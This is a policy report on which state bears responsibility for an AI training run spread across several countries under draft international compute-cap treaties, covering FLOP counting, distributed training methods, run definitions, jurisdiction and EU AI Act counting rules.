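# Which State Answers for an AI Training Run Carried Out in Several Countries Under an International Compute Limit

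## What a compute limit is and why a run in several countries is hard to place

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the computation that may be used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. No such limit is in force, but researchers have drafted treaties that would create one. Under such a treaty, each government would have to know which training runs it must stop or count against its share of a total. This is easy when a company trains a model in one data centre in its own country, but harder when the chips are in three countries, the company directing them is from a fourth, and a fifth licensed their export.

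### Training and how to count it

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model in small pieces (tokens, each a word or part of a word), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It does this trillions of times. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. This report measures the arithmetic in a training run by the total number of FLOP, not the number per second.

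A common rule of thumb gives the total from two quantities that the developer knows:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, so another four. Take a model with 33.3 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text:

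6 × (3.33 × 10^10) × (1.0 × 10^13) ≈ 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The estimate is rough. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only that fraction should be counted in the formula. The estimate also leaves out failed attempts and small trial runs, which can add a good deal to the total computation a developer uses.

Someone who knows nothing about the model can calculate the same total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they achieved. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a real training job, so a thousand of them take about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP. The developer can use either method, but the owner of a data centre that houses part of a run can use only the hardware method, and only for that part.

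### The two drafts

Two draft treaties set specific compute limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states prohibit AI systems whose development takes more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, states would have to regulate developers but not forbid the work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to delay AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would also prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of that draft adds a ban on post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP.

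These are low ceilings by current standards. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so a ceiling of 10^24 would have ruled out both. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP also doesn't require unusual equipment. Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100s at roughly $500,000, so the thousand chips in the calculation above would cost about $30 million.

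The worry is about what models can do, and Miotti calls computation an imperfect proxy for that capability. Scher and colleagues base their argument for counting computation on verification, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors have some hope of finding. By the estimate they use, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so both drafts let the parties or a treaty body revise the numbers.

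Miotti's draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and faster to process. Read literally, the definition leaves it unclear how to count those operations, which could cause problems even for a run in a single country. The figures below count every operation as one, whatever its precision.

### Where the politics stand

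Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Their coalition would begin with the United States and China. Talks between those two governments have made some progress, but none of the reported progress concerns the amount of computation.

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said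 afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

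The financial news site BigGo Finance went further, reporting in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the two presidents agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The phrase is too vague to establish a cap on training, and it is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition, quoted by VOA, to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

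AI companies have lately asked for limits of their own, but mostly on time and capability rather than computation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in September to slow AI progress, with coordination between governments as the last of three steps. He also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, while the leaders of OpenAI, a rival developer, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens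 to Chinese AI?* does include a cap on companies' computation in the scenario it treats as most representative of a slowdown, but that scenario is hypothetical and concerns only American companies.

Export controls come closer to the cross-border problem than any of this. The United States already allows some advanced chips into China only under licence. TechRadar also reports new American restrictions on access to advanced processors through overseas data centres, aimed at Chinese organisations that rent computing power abroad without buying the hardware. American officials have therefore recognised that chips can be in one country while their user comes from another, but their rules govern who may have access, not the total FLOP anyone uses.

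### Two kinds of limit

Both drafts set a per-run ceiling, under which no training run may exceed a certain size, whoever conducts it. (Strictly, Miotti's threshold applies to the finished system, which matters when deciding what counts as a single run.) A treaty could also give each party a national allowance, which would cap the combined size of all its runs. Neither draft does this, but negotiators might well want it, because a per-run ceiling alone lets a rich state do any number of runs just below the ceiling.

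The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which MIRI lists among the precedents for its draft, used both kinds of limit. It held each new battleship to 35,000 tons and capped each navy's total battleship tonnage, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. It was clear which total each ship counted toward because a battleship belongs to one navy, whereas a training run carried out in several countries doesn't belong to a single state in that way.

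The type of limit determines what must be decided about such a run. Under a per-run ceiling, the run's size alone shows that it is prohibited, and states must decide which of them has to stop it. Under a national allowance, the run may be lawful, and the dispute is over which state's total it counts towards. States' motives would also differ. A state with a large unused allowance might be happy to have a run counted against it in exchange for hosting the data centre, but no state gains from being the one that should have stopped a prohibited run.

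Counting and responsibility therefore need separate treatment. A counting rule determines which party's limit a run, or a share of it, counts against. Legal responsibility arises when a state breaches an obligation. If a party has an allowance of 5 × 10^24 FLOP a year and a run of 2 × 10^24 counts against it, the party has 3 × 10^24 left and has done nothing wrong. But a government that knows a prohibited run is under way in a data centre on its soil and does nothing may well have breached the treaty, even if the whole run counts against another country's limit. Counting a run against a party can itself establish a breach if it pushes the party over its allowance. Even then, someone has to justify the counting rule before anyone can use it to accuse a state.

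### The example run

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains the model from the calculation above from scratch. The model has 33.3 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, using chips in three countries. The run takes 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the agreement's per-run ceiling of 10^24.

| State | Part in the run | FLOP on its territory | Party to the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
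| A | Host state | 0.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| B | Host state; the data centre is state-owned | 0.7 × 10^24 | Yes |
| C | Host state | 0.5 × 10^24 | No |
| D | Home state: the developer is incorporated there | None | Yes |
| E | Exporting state: it licensed the export of the chips and attached conditions | None | Yes |

The three sites train the same model. Each processes its own portion of the text, and at intervals the sites exchange the changes they have made to the parameters. Developers have already used this method across distant sites. The result is a single model, no part of which can be attributed to A or B alone.

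Each host's share is below the ceiling, but the whole run is twice the ceiling, and any two shares together also exceed it. A and B, both parties, account for 1.5 × 10^24 between them, so the run would be too large even without C's share.

The shares are not small, either. Even C's, the smallest, is fifty times the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring. If that rule applied, A and B would both have a large training job reported on their territory, and each could look at its own figure and find it lawful. Whether A's report ought to say 0.8 or 2.0 × 10^24 is exactly the sort of thing a treaty would have to settle. C, as a non-party, need not report anything. (Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to non-parties altogether, so under their draft C could take part only if that control had come too late or failed.)

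The host states would also find it hard to tell when the run crosses the limit. If each site's share of the work stays constant, the run reaches 10^24 FLOP at its halfway point, after 5 trillion tokens. By then A has hosted 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP, B 0.35 × 10^24 and C 0.25 × 10^24, so no meter in any of the three countries shows a figure close to the ceiling. The developer in State D can calculate the total from the number of parameters and the number of tokens processed, but none of the computation takes place on D's territory. E can check whether the buyers of its chips kept to the export conditions, but those conditions may not mention training runs.

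## Training runs that have already spanned distant sites

Developers have been training single models across distant sites for several years, so the example run needs no new technology. Most published accounts, though, describe sites in one country or don't give the sites' locations. The training method also determines what evidence of a run exists at each site, which matters to any government that has to declare its part.

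### How distant sites train one model

Inside a data centre, very fast cables let chips exchange corrections after every training step. Training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over the internet would take 5,000 years at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Low-communication training gets round this by having each site work alone for long stretches. The method behind most of the runs below is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe how they used it to train a model over the internet:

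1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own portion of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps. For INTELLECT-1 this was 100 steps, or about 38 minutes.
3. Each site compares its new parameters with the ones it started from. The differences, one number per parameter, make up its update.
4. The sites compress their updates, exchange them and average them.
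5. Every site applies the averaged update to the parameters it started from. All the copies are now identical again, and the next round begins.

Suppose one parameter stands at 0.50 at the start of a round, and the sites in States A, B and C finish with 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48. The changes are −0.06, −0.04 and −0.02, which average −0.04, so all three sites begin the next round at 0.46. (Many systems also carry over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which improves the model.)

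Compression makes the exchange practical on slow links. Jaghouar and colleagues rounded each number in an update from 32 bits to 8. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, went much further. Out of every 4,096 numbers, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Compared with sending all 4,096 at 32 bits each, the saving is

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

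Each site recorded what it had left out and added most of it to later updates, so small but persistent changes still reached the model.

### What crosses the border and what stays on record

During a run like the example, the chips stay in place and the sites send each other updates. An update for the model with 33.3 billion parameters would be about 133 gigabytes uncompressed, or less than one gigabyte with Covenant-72B's compression. Its size depends on the number of parameters, not on the amount of computation used to produce it. State A's site does 60% more arithmetic than State C's, but if both send updates at the same intervals, they send the same amount of data. Measuring data at the border therefore wouldn't reveal the two states' shares of the computation.

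The model also crosses borders, because each site needs a full copy before it can start training. Sites that joined INTELLECT-1 late spent 30 to 60 minutes downloading the current copy from another participant. Each host state in the example therefore has the whole model on its territory, updated at every exchange, although it hosts only part of the computation.

Network traffic might reveal that a site is part of a larger training run. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) suggest checking how much data a site exchanges and with which internet addresses. They expect this to be difficult unless cloud companies share information, and note that a developer could disguise the pattern by exchanging data less often.

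The training software keeps much better records. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo, built at Google, in which the sites no longer wait for one another. A central program, the syncer, collects and merges their updates. After every step, each site reports to the syncer its total steps and the number of steps and tokens it has processed since its last merged update. Multiplying the tokens by six and by the number of parameters gives the site's FLOP over that period. But the token counters reset with each merged update, so a total for the whole run exists only if someone saves the reports and adds them up.

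The sites' machines also store the latest step count they have received for every other participant, and engineers can use the logs to replay a run exactly. A data centre in State A could therefore contain evidence that sites in B and C were working on the same model. But these files belong to the developer, and the building's owner may not have access to them.

The syncer doesn't need AI chips. In Google's system it runs on ordinary processors, so in the example it could be in State D or in a sixth country with no other part in the run. An inspector who looked only for AI chips would miss the machines where all the counts come together.

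The weights that the syncer gives each site's update appear in these records, but they don't work as a counting rule because they don't match the sites' shares of the FLOP. Each weight is the number of tokens the site processed multiplied by its tokens per step. If the three sites in the example take the same number of steps, but A processes the most text per step and C the least, the weights are about 46% for A, 36% for B and 18% for C, while their shares of the FLOP are 40%, 35% and 25%.

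The software also makes a run hard to stop from one country. When a site goes offline, the syncer sets that site's weight to zero and continues with the others. If State A closed its data centre, the run would continue more slowly in B and C. INTELLECT-1 ran on more fragile software, and when four of its twelve machines dropped out at once, the team had to go back to a saved copy of the model, but they lost only some time.

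### Which runs crossed a border

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed from decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across physically distant sites, while in decentralised training, community members contribute the chips without a central organisation coordinating them. The example run is distributed, because the developer in State D directs all three sites. Real runs can be harder to classify. Kryś and colleagues call INTELLECT-1 decentralised because many parties supplied machines, but the start-up Prime Intellect led it, and Lidin and colleagues point out that it admitted only approved participants.

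The table sets these runs beside Google's largest published test of its new method, which Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, announced in April.

| Run | Model | Sites | Links between sites | Border crossing shown? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini; GPT-4.5 | Sizes not public | Several data centres each; distances not public | Not public | No | Kryś and colleagues |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Up to eight data centres in five countries | 0.5 to 4 gigabits a second | Yes | Jaghouar and colleagues |
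| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion parameters | Four regions of the United States | 2 to 5 gigabits a second | No, all in one country | Douillard |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 participants per round | 0.5 gigabits a second down, 0.11 up | Likely, but no countries named | Lidin and colleagues |

Large companies were using several data centres for training without waiting for the newer methods. According to *Multicluster training*, a technical reference page, Google trained Gemini at multiple sites that stayed synchronised throughout, and OpenAI has confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5. Neither fact implies that training crossed a border, since a run could use several sites in one country. SemiAnalysis describes four Google campuses in the American Midwest as one future training cluster. They are in and around Omaha, Council Bluffs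 and Lincoln, and the furthest is about 50 miles from the rest.

Google's 2026 test covered much longer distances, but a single company ran it in a single country. Douillard reports that training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. In Google's comparisons the resulting models were about as good, averaging 64.1% on a set of standard tests against 64.4% for conventional training. Epoch AI is less optimistic about the method in general, concluding from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. Douillard, Rush and colleagues find that the gap narrows as models grow, although the largest model in their comparison had only 9 billion parameters. If Epoch AI's figure holds for larger models, a FLOP ceiling would restrict a run at many sites more than a run at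 one, because the developer would need more computation to get an equally capable model.

A site can also join for only part of a run. In one set of experiments, Douillard, Rush and colleagues increased the number of sites from four to as many as sixteen whenever spare chips became available. With the most extra chips, training took 62% of the usual time and used the same total FLOP. A government hosting a temporary site wouldn't know its share of such a run in advance, and the developer might not either.

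INTELLECT-1 is the clearest documented case of a training run that crossed borders. Over 42 days in October and November 2024, Jaghouar and colleagues trained it on machines from 30 contributors in North America, Europe and Asia, with up to 112 H100 chips working at once. Distance slowed the exchanges between sites, which typically took 103 seconds when all the sites were in the United States, 382 seconds when they included Europe, and 469 seconds when they also included Asia. Even with Asia included, the chips were computing 83% of the time. The finished model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It beat several older models trained on similar amounts of text, but scored below Meta's LLaMA-13B, which had reached 46.9% after training on the same number of tokens in one place. Kryś and colleagues report that Nous Research, another start-up, has also trained a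 model of roughly this size across different continents.

Covenant-72B is the largest of the internet runs, and its participants' locations are the least clearly reported. The company Covenant AI let anyone join who could supply at least eight Nvidia B200s, a newer and faster chip than the H100. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. (Even compressed, an update for a model this size is about 2 gigabytes and would take over two minutes to upload at 0.11 gigabits a second, so the speed limit in the table may have applied to each chip rather than each participant.) The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B, which did better on some other tests.

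Lidin and colleagues call the run globally distributed, so it probably crossed borders. But they counted participants by their identifiers on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and an identifier can pass to a new owner without revealing where that owner's chips are. The updates went through online storage run by Cloudflare, an internet company, whose servers could have been in countries that contributed no chips. Even with a complete ledger, it would be difficult to list the states that hosted the run.

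### How close these runs come to the ceiling

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives a total for Covenant-72B:

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is just under half the ceiling of 10^24, and about eight times the 6 × 10^22 FLOP that Epoch AI calculates for INTELLECT-1. The chips probably did more work than this, because an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the system merged updates from only 16.9 of them into the model. If the others each did as much computation, the total is about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A treaty would have to specify whether rejected work counts.

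At least 70 participants shared the 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so the average contribution was less than 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring starting at 10^22 FLOP. The average contribution was below that threshold, although the whole run was 48 times the threshold.

Even the whole Covenant-72B run used only about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the largest training run known when the article appeared. Today's largest runs are probably bigger, since Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year.

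Epoch AI concludes from this gap that internet training is unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. This is reassuring for governments that want to regulate only the most powerful models, but much less so for a treaty with its ceiling at 10^24. Epoch AI also estimates that the largest internet runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. At that pace, they would go from the size of Covenant-72B to the ceiling in three months. The estimate rests on a small number of projects and growth may well slow, but a single run with slightly more than twice the compute of Covenant-72B would reach the ceiling.

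### A plan for a run in several states

Small companies carried out the documented training runs that crossed borders, but governments could organise far larger ones. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for RAND, examines whether European countries could train frontier models by connecting their data centres. At the start of 2026, Europe had AI chips equivalent to about 123,000 H100s, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States, and no single European cluster was large enough to train a frontier model. Distributed training would let governments use the existing chips together.

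Andersson Lipcsey and Negele think splitting training across sites would help more with two other European problems, electricity supply and politics. Electricity companies are more willing to supply several modest sites than one very large one, and the sites can queue for grid connections in different countries at the same time. More countries would also get a data centre and its benefits, and countries outside the European Union would be easier to include. They recommend faster permits, a list of pre-approved sites and clearer rules on how data protection and sovereignty law apply when training data moves between member states.

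This proposed run would be multinational by design, and it would exceed a low compute limit almost immediately. At the speed used earlier for the H100, 123,000 of these chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in under six hours, and a tenth as many would take a little over two days. Under a per-run ceiling at that level, the plan would be unlawful from the outset. Under national allowances it might be possible, but the governments would need to agree beforehand whose allowance the run would use, and any partner from outside the Union might not be a party to the agreement.

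### Why the largest runs may stay on single sites

Multi-state runs may remain rare among the largest training runs. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses for as long as they can get enough power. Long-distance links add points of failure and make it harder to schedule work and save progress. Building in several places requires several sets of permits. The next advance in training might also need constant communication between chips, which would favour companies that had put them all in one place.

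Neither cost nor physics prevents a training run from spanning distant sites. In the same article, Epoch AI analyses a 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre-optic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI thinks companies would spread runs above 10 gigawatts across several sites because no single location could supply the power. Those sites could still all be in one country.

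Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on ways to link data centres across campuses or regions, although delays and congestion on long links remain a problem. *Multicluster training* quotes Scott Guthrie, a Microsoft executive, as saying that the company can combine data centres around the world into one supercomputer for training. In those remarks, he didn't identify a model that Microsoft had trained in more than one country.

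Purpose-built networks would also be comparatively easy to monitor, because governments can find large data centres and the dedicated cables between them. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP also covers runs in much more ordinary facilities. At the H100 speed used above, the example run would need fewer than a thousand chips for two months, with about 390 in State A, 340 in B and 240 in C.

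## What counts as one run, and as a run within a state's jurisdiction

If the work at the three sites in the example counts as three training runs, each is below the ceiling and no state has anything to stop. If it counts as one run, it is twice the ceiling, but a government may still have no duty to act unless the run, or whoever conducts it, falls within its jurisdiction. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a fairly workable definition of a run but does not define jurisdiction.

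### Whether location matters

Article II of that draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Its examples range from pre-training (the long opening stage, in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data) to fine-tuning on narrower tasks. The definition doesn't specify a place, owner or time limit, so a process spread over three countries fits it.

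The definition's examples include "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", in which a developer trains many versions of a model under different settings to see which work best. Those versions can train on separate machines that exchange nothing, yet the draft lists the search as a single process. If unconnected jobs can make up one run, sites that exchange updates every half hour presumably can too.

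The draft's definition of a chip cluster supports the same conclusion. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The long-distance runs described earlier mostly used links of 5 gigabits a second or less. They might well fall outside the bandwidth test, but the wording about shared workloads would cover them. The notes to the draft also say that the size limit for unmonitored clusters should make it difficult to train across several small groups of chips, so the drafters had distributed training in mind.

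The cluster definition, though, only determines which chips must be in declared and monitored facilities, while the ceiling applies to runs. The examples of clusters are also all single systems or single sites, such as three servers in the same building.

Adding up work from several sites requires a common unit. Scher and colleagues count the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number in the format the developer used, whichever is higher. A site in State B therefore couldn't halve its counted share by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

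### Three ways to divide the work

If A and B train one model in parallel and contribute 0.8 × 10^24 and 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP, this is one run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which the draft prohibits. A developer who wanted to avoid the ceiling could claim that these are two processes, because between exchanges each site works on its own copy with slightly different parameters. That claim is weak because the copies become identical again at every exchange, and the only purpose of the work in between is to improve the shared model. The definition also refers to "an AI's parameters", and the training produces only one AI.

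The developer's argument gets stronger as the exchanges become less frequent. The work might well count as two runs under the draft if the two sites trained separately from the same starting copy and averaged their parameters only once, at the end, a step that takes almost no computation.

Now suppose A hosts the pre-training, at 0.95 × 10^24 FLOP, and B hosts the post-training, at 0.09 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft defines pre-training as "the training run by which an AI's parameters are initially optimized" and post-training as "a training run executed after" it. These are therefore two runs with separate ceilings, 10^24 and 10^23 FLOP respectively. Both are lawful, although they total 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP. The result would be the same if A hosted both stages.

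The draft doesn't cap the number of post-training runs either. Ten runs of 0.09 × 10^24 FLOP each would bring the model's total to 1.85 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve each run, since each exceeds 10^22 FLOP, and they could refuse, but they couldn't cite a ceiling as the reason. The drafters may have overlooked this, because in their commentary they explain the lower post-training ceiling as a way to restrict changes to models that existed before the agreement.

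In the last case, the developer stops general training in A at 0.95 × 10^24 FLOP, loads the saved copy in B and continues the same training for another 0.09 × 10^24. The compute totals are the same as for pre-training followed by post-training, but the result under the draft seems to be the opposite. Long runs often stop and restart from saved copies, as INTELLECT-1 did when four machines dropped out, so an interruption can't by itself end a run. The wording of Article IV supports this. The treaty's technical body may "pause" a run until it is safe for the run "to proceed", and a run that a party has halted may "resume" only with approval. A run that can resume is still the same run, so this is one run of 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP and is unlawful.

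The developer could reply that pre-training ended when A's site shut down, and that B's contribution is post-training within the lower ceiling. The best answer is that the definition of pre-training covers general learning "prior to any task- or domain-specific adaptation". B's site is continuing that general learning, so pre-training isn't over. But a developer could make this less clear by mixing some specialised text into the training data before the move.

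Whether the resumed part counts as a continuation or as post-training matters less when that part is large. If A's site stopped at 0.8 × 10^24 and B's added 0.7 × 10^24, B's part would be unlawful either way. As a continuation, it would bring the run's total to 1.5 × 10^24, and as post-training it would be seven times the lower ceiling.

### Counting by the finished model

Miotti avoids most of these questions by applying the ceiling to AI systems and measuring "the compute required to develop" them, so a finished model's total is the same however the developer divides the work.

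European Union law is similar but much more detailed. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but it doesn't cap training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts toward that total. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

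Under the guidelines, a model remains the same model from the start of its large pre-training run through all later development by its provider or on the provider's behalf. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A pause, a new stage of training or a move to another country doesn't start a new count. If a developer combines the parameters of several models, the computation used for all of them counts. This applies to training at separate sites even if the sites average their results only once.

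The table applies each rule to the divisions of work above, with figures in units of 10^24 FLOP. The EU column shows only the total because all the models are far below the EU's threshold.

| Division of the work | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | EU total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.8) and B (0.7) in parallel, with regular exchanges | One run of 1.5, unlawful | 1.5, unlawful | 1.5 |
| A (0.8) and B (0.7) in parallel, averaged once at the end | Probably two lawful runs | 1.5, unlawful | 1.5 |
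| Pre-training in A (0.95), post-training in B (0.09) | Two lawful runs | 1.04, unlawful | 1.04 |
| General training stopped in A (0.95) and resumed in B (0.09) | Probably one run of 1.04, unlawful | 1.04, unlawful | 1.04 |

In the European Commission's version of the hardware method, the speed is the chips' peak speed multiplied by the fraction of it they achieved. Where the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. The same addition works across sites. The example run used about 970 H100s for two months (5.2 × 10^6 seconds), at 40% of a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second:

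(390 + 340 + 240) × (5.2 × 10^6) × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The guidelines also cover computation that doesn't directly train the model. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, the total includes the computation for all 100. It excludes tests of the finished model and research experiments that only informed the engineers. If a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, the computation used to train the parent doesn't count towards the smaller model's total. A parent trained in A would therefore add nothing to the total of a model trained in B, although it would have a total of its own.

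These rules don't quite settle whether rejected work counts. In a typical round of the Covenant-72B run, the system merged updates from only about 17 of 24 participants. The treatment of discarded samples suggests counting all 24, since the selection required a larger pool. But the rejected updates never changed the model, and the main item on the Commission's list is computation that contributes directly to parameter updates. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends counting only that kind of computation by default. On that basis, the about seven rejected contributions would not count.

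A treaty would need to change some of the EU rules before adopting them. Providers' estimates may be off by 30%, so a reported total of 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP could be as much as 1.04 × 10^24, which is above the treaty's ceiling. The result can also depend on who continues the training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If a different company in B continued training from A's saved copy, adding 0.09 × 10^24 FLOP to the original 0.95 × 10^24, it would have used less than a tenth of the original compute and so would not become a provider. Erben and colleagues also warn that frequent updates make it harder to tell a new model from a modified one, which would be a problem for Miotti too.

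The counting rules may change. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the summary of the amendments in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no changes to how providers count compute. But the Commission's priorities for 2026 include a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

### Three readings of jurisdiction

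Under Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party agrees not to conduct runs above the ceiling and to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. Article II defines twenty terms, but not "jurisdiction", "conduct" or "permit".

An entity could be within a state's jurisdiction because of where it is or acts (territory), because it is that state's company (nationality), or because the state can in practice direct or stop it (control). In the example run, these readings cover different organisations. The table omits State C because it is a non-party and so has no duties under any reading.

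| Reading | State A | State B | State D | State E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | The data centre's operator, and perhaps the developer while it uses machines there | The state-owned operator, and perhaps the developer | The developer, if its staff direct the run from D | Nobody involved in the training |
| Nationality | The operator, if it is an A company | The state-owned operator | The developer | Only the chip exporter, if it is an E company |
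| Control | The operator, through permits and power supply | The operator, through ownership | The developer, through orders to the company | At most the chips' buyers, through export conditions |

Nationality fits the wording of Article IV well, because the promise concerns an "entity" and not a place. A company from D is still from D when its chips are in A. But if nationality were the only test, a company from outside the agreement could rent chips in A and train whatever it liked without any party breaking Article IV. The draft's commentary rules this out. It says that outsiders might rent chips in member states, but that the treaty body would monitor those chips to prevent violations of Article IV. Jurisdiction must therefore depend partly on territory.

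Territory can't easily be the only test either. Article I requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", and "jurisdictions" would add nothing if it only meant borders. The example run comes under Article I too, because Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

Control is the most practical test, since it identifies the governments that can end the run. It is also the hardest to apply, because control comes in degrees. B owns its data centre and can switch it off. E may be able to threaten to refuse future licences to the buyers of its chips, but that gives it much less control over the run.

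The best reading is probably that any one of these links is enough. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous training anywhere, and a narrow reading would leave gaps that a developer could exploit. On the broad reading, A, B and D all have duties over the same run. That does little harm under a per-run ceiling, though each government might wait for another to act. Under a national allowance, the broad reading would not work as a counting rule, because the same 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP would count toward three states' totals.

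### Whether a cloud provider conducts its customer's run

A state breaks the promise not to permit a prohibited run only if someone within its jurisdiction conducts one. If hosting counts as conducting, then A has a local operator to answer for, and B may itself have conducted part of the run through its state-owned data centre. If only the developer conducts the run, A can have broken the promise only if a company in D that uses machines in A is within A's jurisdiction.

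The draft mostly points to the developer. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a party must submit all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. A cloud company that rents out chips wouldn't normally have any of this, but its customer would. A separate article on verification mentions cluster operators declaring chip workloads, which suggests the drafters saw operating chips and conducting a run as different roles.

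Contracts could blur the distinction. A data-centre company might supply only chips and electricity, or its engineers might also run the training software and restart failed jobs for a customer who only pays and receives the model. In the second arrangement, the company would seem to be conducting the run, and the customer could claim that it was not. The EU definition covers such a customer by including anyone who "has" a model developed, and a treaty could use similar words.

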